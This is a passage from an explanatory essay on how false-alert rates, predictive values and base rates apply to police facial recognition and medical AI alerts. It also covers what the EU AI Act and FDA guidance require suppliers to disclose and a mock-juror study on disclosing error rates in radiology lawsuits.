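The force quotes the first figure as its false alert rate. Since almost nobody who walks past is on the watchlist, this is close to the false-alarm rate and implies a correct-rejection rate of 99.9997%. The second figure is an upper limit, because it assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert and that no other alert was correct. South East Londoner reports, from the force's deployment records, that 0.56% of alerts in 2025 were false. That makes the PPV about 99.4%, which is the figure an officer needs when an alert arrives.

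Both error rates are low, but one can be low while the other is high. In 2020, 87.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were false. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against the technology, reports that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces in a pilot at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false. False alerts were therefore 0.0003% of faces scanned, the same as the Metropolitan Police's rate, but 100% of alerts.

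A single alert is weak evidence of the PPV of future alerts. The lack of correct alerts is more informative, because there would have been about 100 if the pilot had produced them at the rate at which the Metropolitan Police made arrests. Perhaps few people on the watchlist used those stations, or perhaps the cameras missed them. We can't tell which from the published counts, because nobody knows how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering an alert.

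The Metropolitan Police's counts have the same gap, so readers can't use them to calculate a hit rate, an NPV, a base rate or an exact overall success rate. A force could measure the hit rate by having volunteers on a test watchlist walk past the cameras. Officers have to rely on the absence of an alert in any case, since they can't check the identity of three million people.

Officers can check alerts, however. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, officers didn't stop four of the 10 people whom the system wrongly flagged, spoke briefly to the other six and arrested none. But a false alert can do harm without an arrest. In an earlier case, officers held a man named Thompson for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he had shown them several identity documents. An officer who knows that 99.4% of alerts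 are correct may find such documents harder to believe, but they are still strong evidence, because few people on a watchlist carry several convincing documents in someone else's name.

The PPV gives the chance that a flagged person is on the watchlist, but people can be on it for different reasons. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* points out that most of the people flagged weren't wanted for arrest. Even when a match is correct, an officer therefore also needs to know why the person is on the list before deciding what to do.

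The average may hide differences between groups as well. Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. The force describes any such imbalances as not statistically significant and notes how small the sample is. How surprising the imbalance is depends on who walked past. If half the faces scanned belonged to Black people and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the 10 would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If the share were 40%, this would happen about 1% of the time. The mix of faces on the watchlist could matter too, because a false alert requires someone on the list to look similar.

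The Metropolitan Police has since quoted slightly different figures. In *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, its commissioner counts 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in the previous year. That is a false alert for 0.0004% of faces, but readers can't calculate the PPV without the total number of alerts for the same year.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk AI systems to give accuracy figures to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Under Article 13, the supplier's instructions must state the accuracy that deployers can expect, the metrics used and any known circumstances that could affect accuracy. Where relevant, the instructions must also help deployers interpret the system's output.

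The Act doesn't specify a metric or require predictive values at the deployer's base rate, so a supplier could apparently comply by stating a hit rate and a correct-rejection rate. But if a supplier quotes a positive predictive value, the base rate is clearly a circumstance that could affect it, and the instructions should arguably show how the value changes with the base rate.

These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

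The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices, including software that flags findings in medical images. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers what suppliers should submit for approval and put on the label. It recommends that labels describe the device's performance using metrics such as AUROC, sensitivity and specificity, the counts of all four outcomes, predictive values and likelihood ratios. It also recommends that suppliers give a confidence interval for every estimate and show how performance differs across patient groups, sites and alert thresholds.

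Predictive values are therefore one option among several, and the recommendations for labels don't include adjusting them to the local base rate. A supplier could truthfully quote a PPV from a test in which half the scans showed a brain bleed, but that figure would be far too high for a hospital where few scans do. If the label also gave the four counts, a careful reader could work out that half the test scans showed a bleed, but a radiologist responding to an alert is unlikely to look them up.

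Other parts of the draft come closer to what operators need. Where users can change the alert threshold, the label should explain how to check the current setting. The FDA's example model card, an optional summary of how a system works and performs, has a space for instructions on testing the system at the user's own site. A hospital could use the results of those tests to calculate its own predictive values.

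The draft also advises suppliers to give people information when they need it, and to consider what else those people might be doing at the time. Suppliers who rely on this information to reduce a risk should test whether users can find and apply it. A supplier could use this test to compare a PPV with a hit rate on the same alert display, though the draft doesn't ask for that comparison.

The FDA's guidance isn't binding, even in its final form. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, which is for documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027.

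Neither set of rules covers the Metropolitan Police's cameras, since the UK has left the EU and the cameras aren't medical devices. Big Brother Watch objects that Parliament has never passed a law specifically to govern live facial recognition.

### Do disclosed error rates change decisions?

Records from deployed systems can show how often alerts are right, but not which statistic would have led users to better decisions. If doctors at Emory responded to more sepsis alerts than doctors at Michigan, the reason might be that Emory displayed the PPV, but it might also be Emory's higher PPV, a different alert threshold or a less busy ward. To isolate the effect of the displayed statistic, a hospital would have to show different statistics to randomly chosen groups of staff who receive the same alerts, and record what each group does when there is an alert and when there is none. No field study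 from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this with clinicians, security screeners or police officers.

In the nearest recent experiment, Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues asked mock jurors to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Some jurors also learned what an AI system had found. Some of those were also told one of its error rates, either the false discovery rate (the share of alerts that are false, or 1 − PPV) or the false omission rate (the share of non-alerts that are misses, or 1 − NPV). AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results.

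| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% |
| It missed the bleed too | 50% |
| It missed the bleed too, and its false omission rate is 1% | 34% |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, and its false discovery rate | 48.8% |

Disclosing the error rates helped the radiologist in both cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports Bernstein's conclusion that the percentages made jurors "more radiologist friendly". The experiment compared disclosing each error rate with disclosing none, so it doesn't show whether a hit rate or an overall success rate would have had the same effect.

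Unlike operators, jurors already knew that there was a bleed and didn't have to look for it while a queue of other scans built up. This difference also affects which statistic they need. To decide whether it was reasonable for the radiologist to stop looking after the AI found nothing, they need the false omission rate, because it describes the risk as it appeared at the time. The AI's hit rate is more useful for judging how hard this bleed was to see. A miss suggests that the bleed was unusually hard to spot if the system finds nearly every bleed, but suggests very little if it finds only half.

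Jurors couldn't tell from a false omission rate of 1% whether the AI missed few bleeds or many, because the rate also depends on how common bleeds are. Suppose the correct-rejection rate is 90%. If 2% of scans show a bleed, a system that finds only half of them has a false omission rate of about 1%. If 10% of scans show a bleed, the system must find about 91% of them for the same rate. Jurors who took 1% to mean that the AI rarely misses a bleed may have been too lenient.

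The results could still affect how radiologists work. When jurors weren't told an error rate, they were 23 percentage points more likely to side against the radiologist if the AI had flagged the bleed than if the AI had also missed it. A radiologist who worries about being sued therefore has more reason to fear missing a bleed after an alert than after no alert. She might spend time checking alerts that are very unlikely to be real, even when the check isn't worth the time, and take less care over scans with no alert. The gap was 15 points when jurors knew the error rates, so a hospital that discloses them might reduce this pressure. Bernstein and his colleagues didn't test how radiologists would respond.
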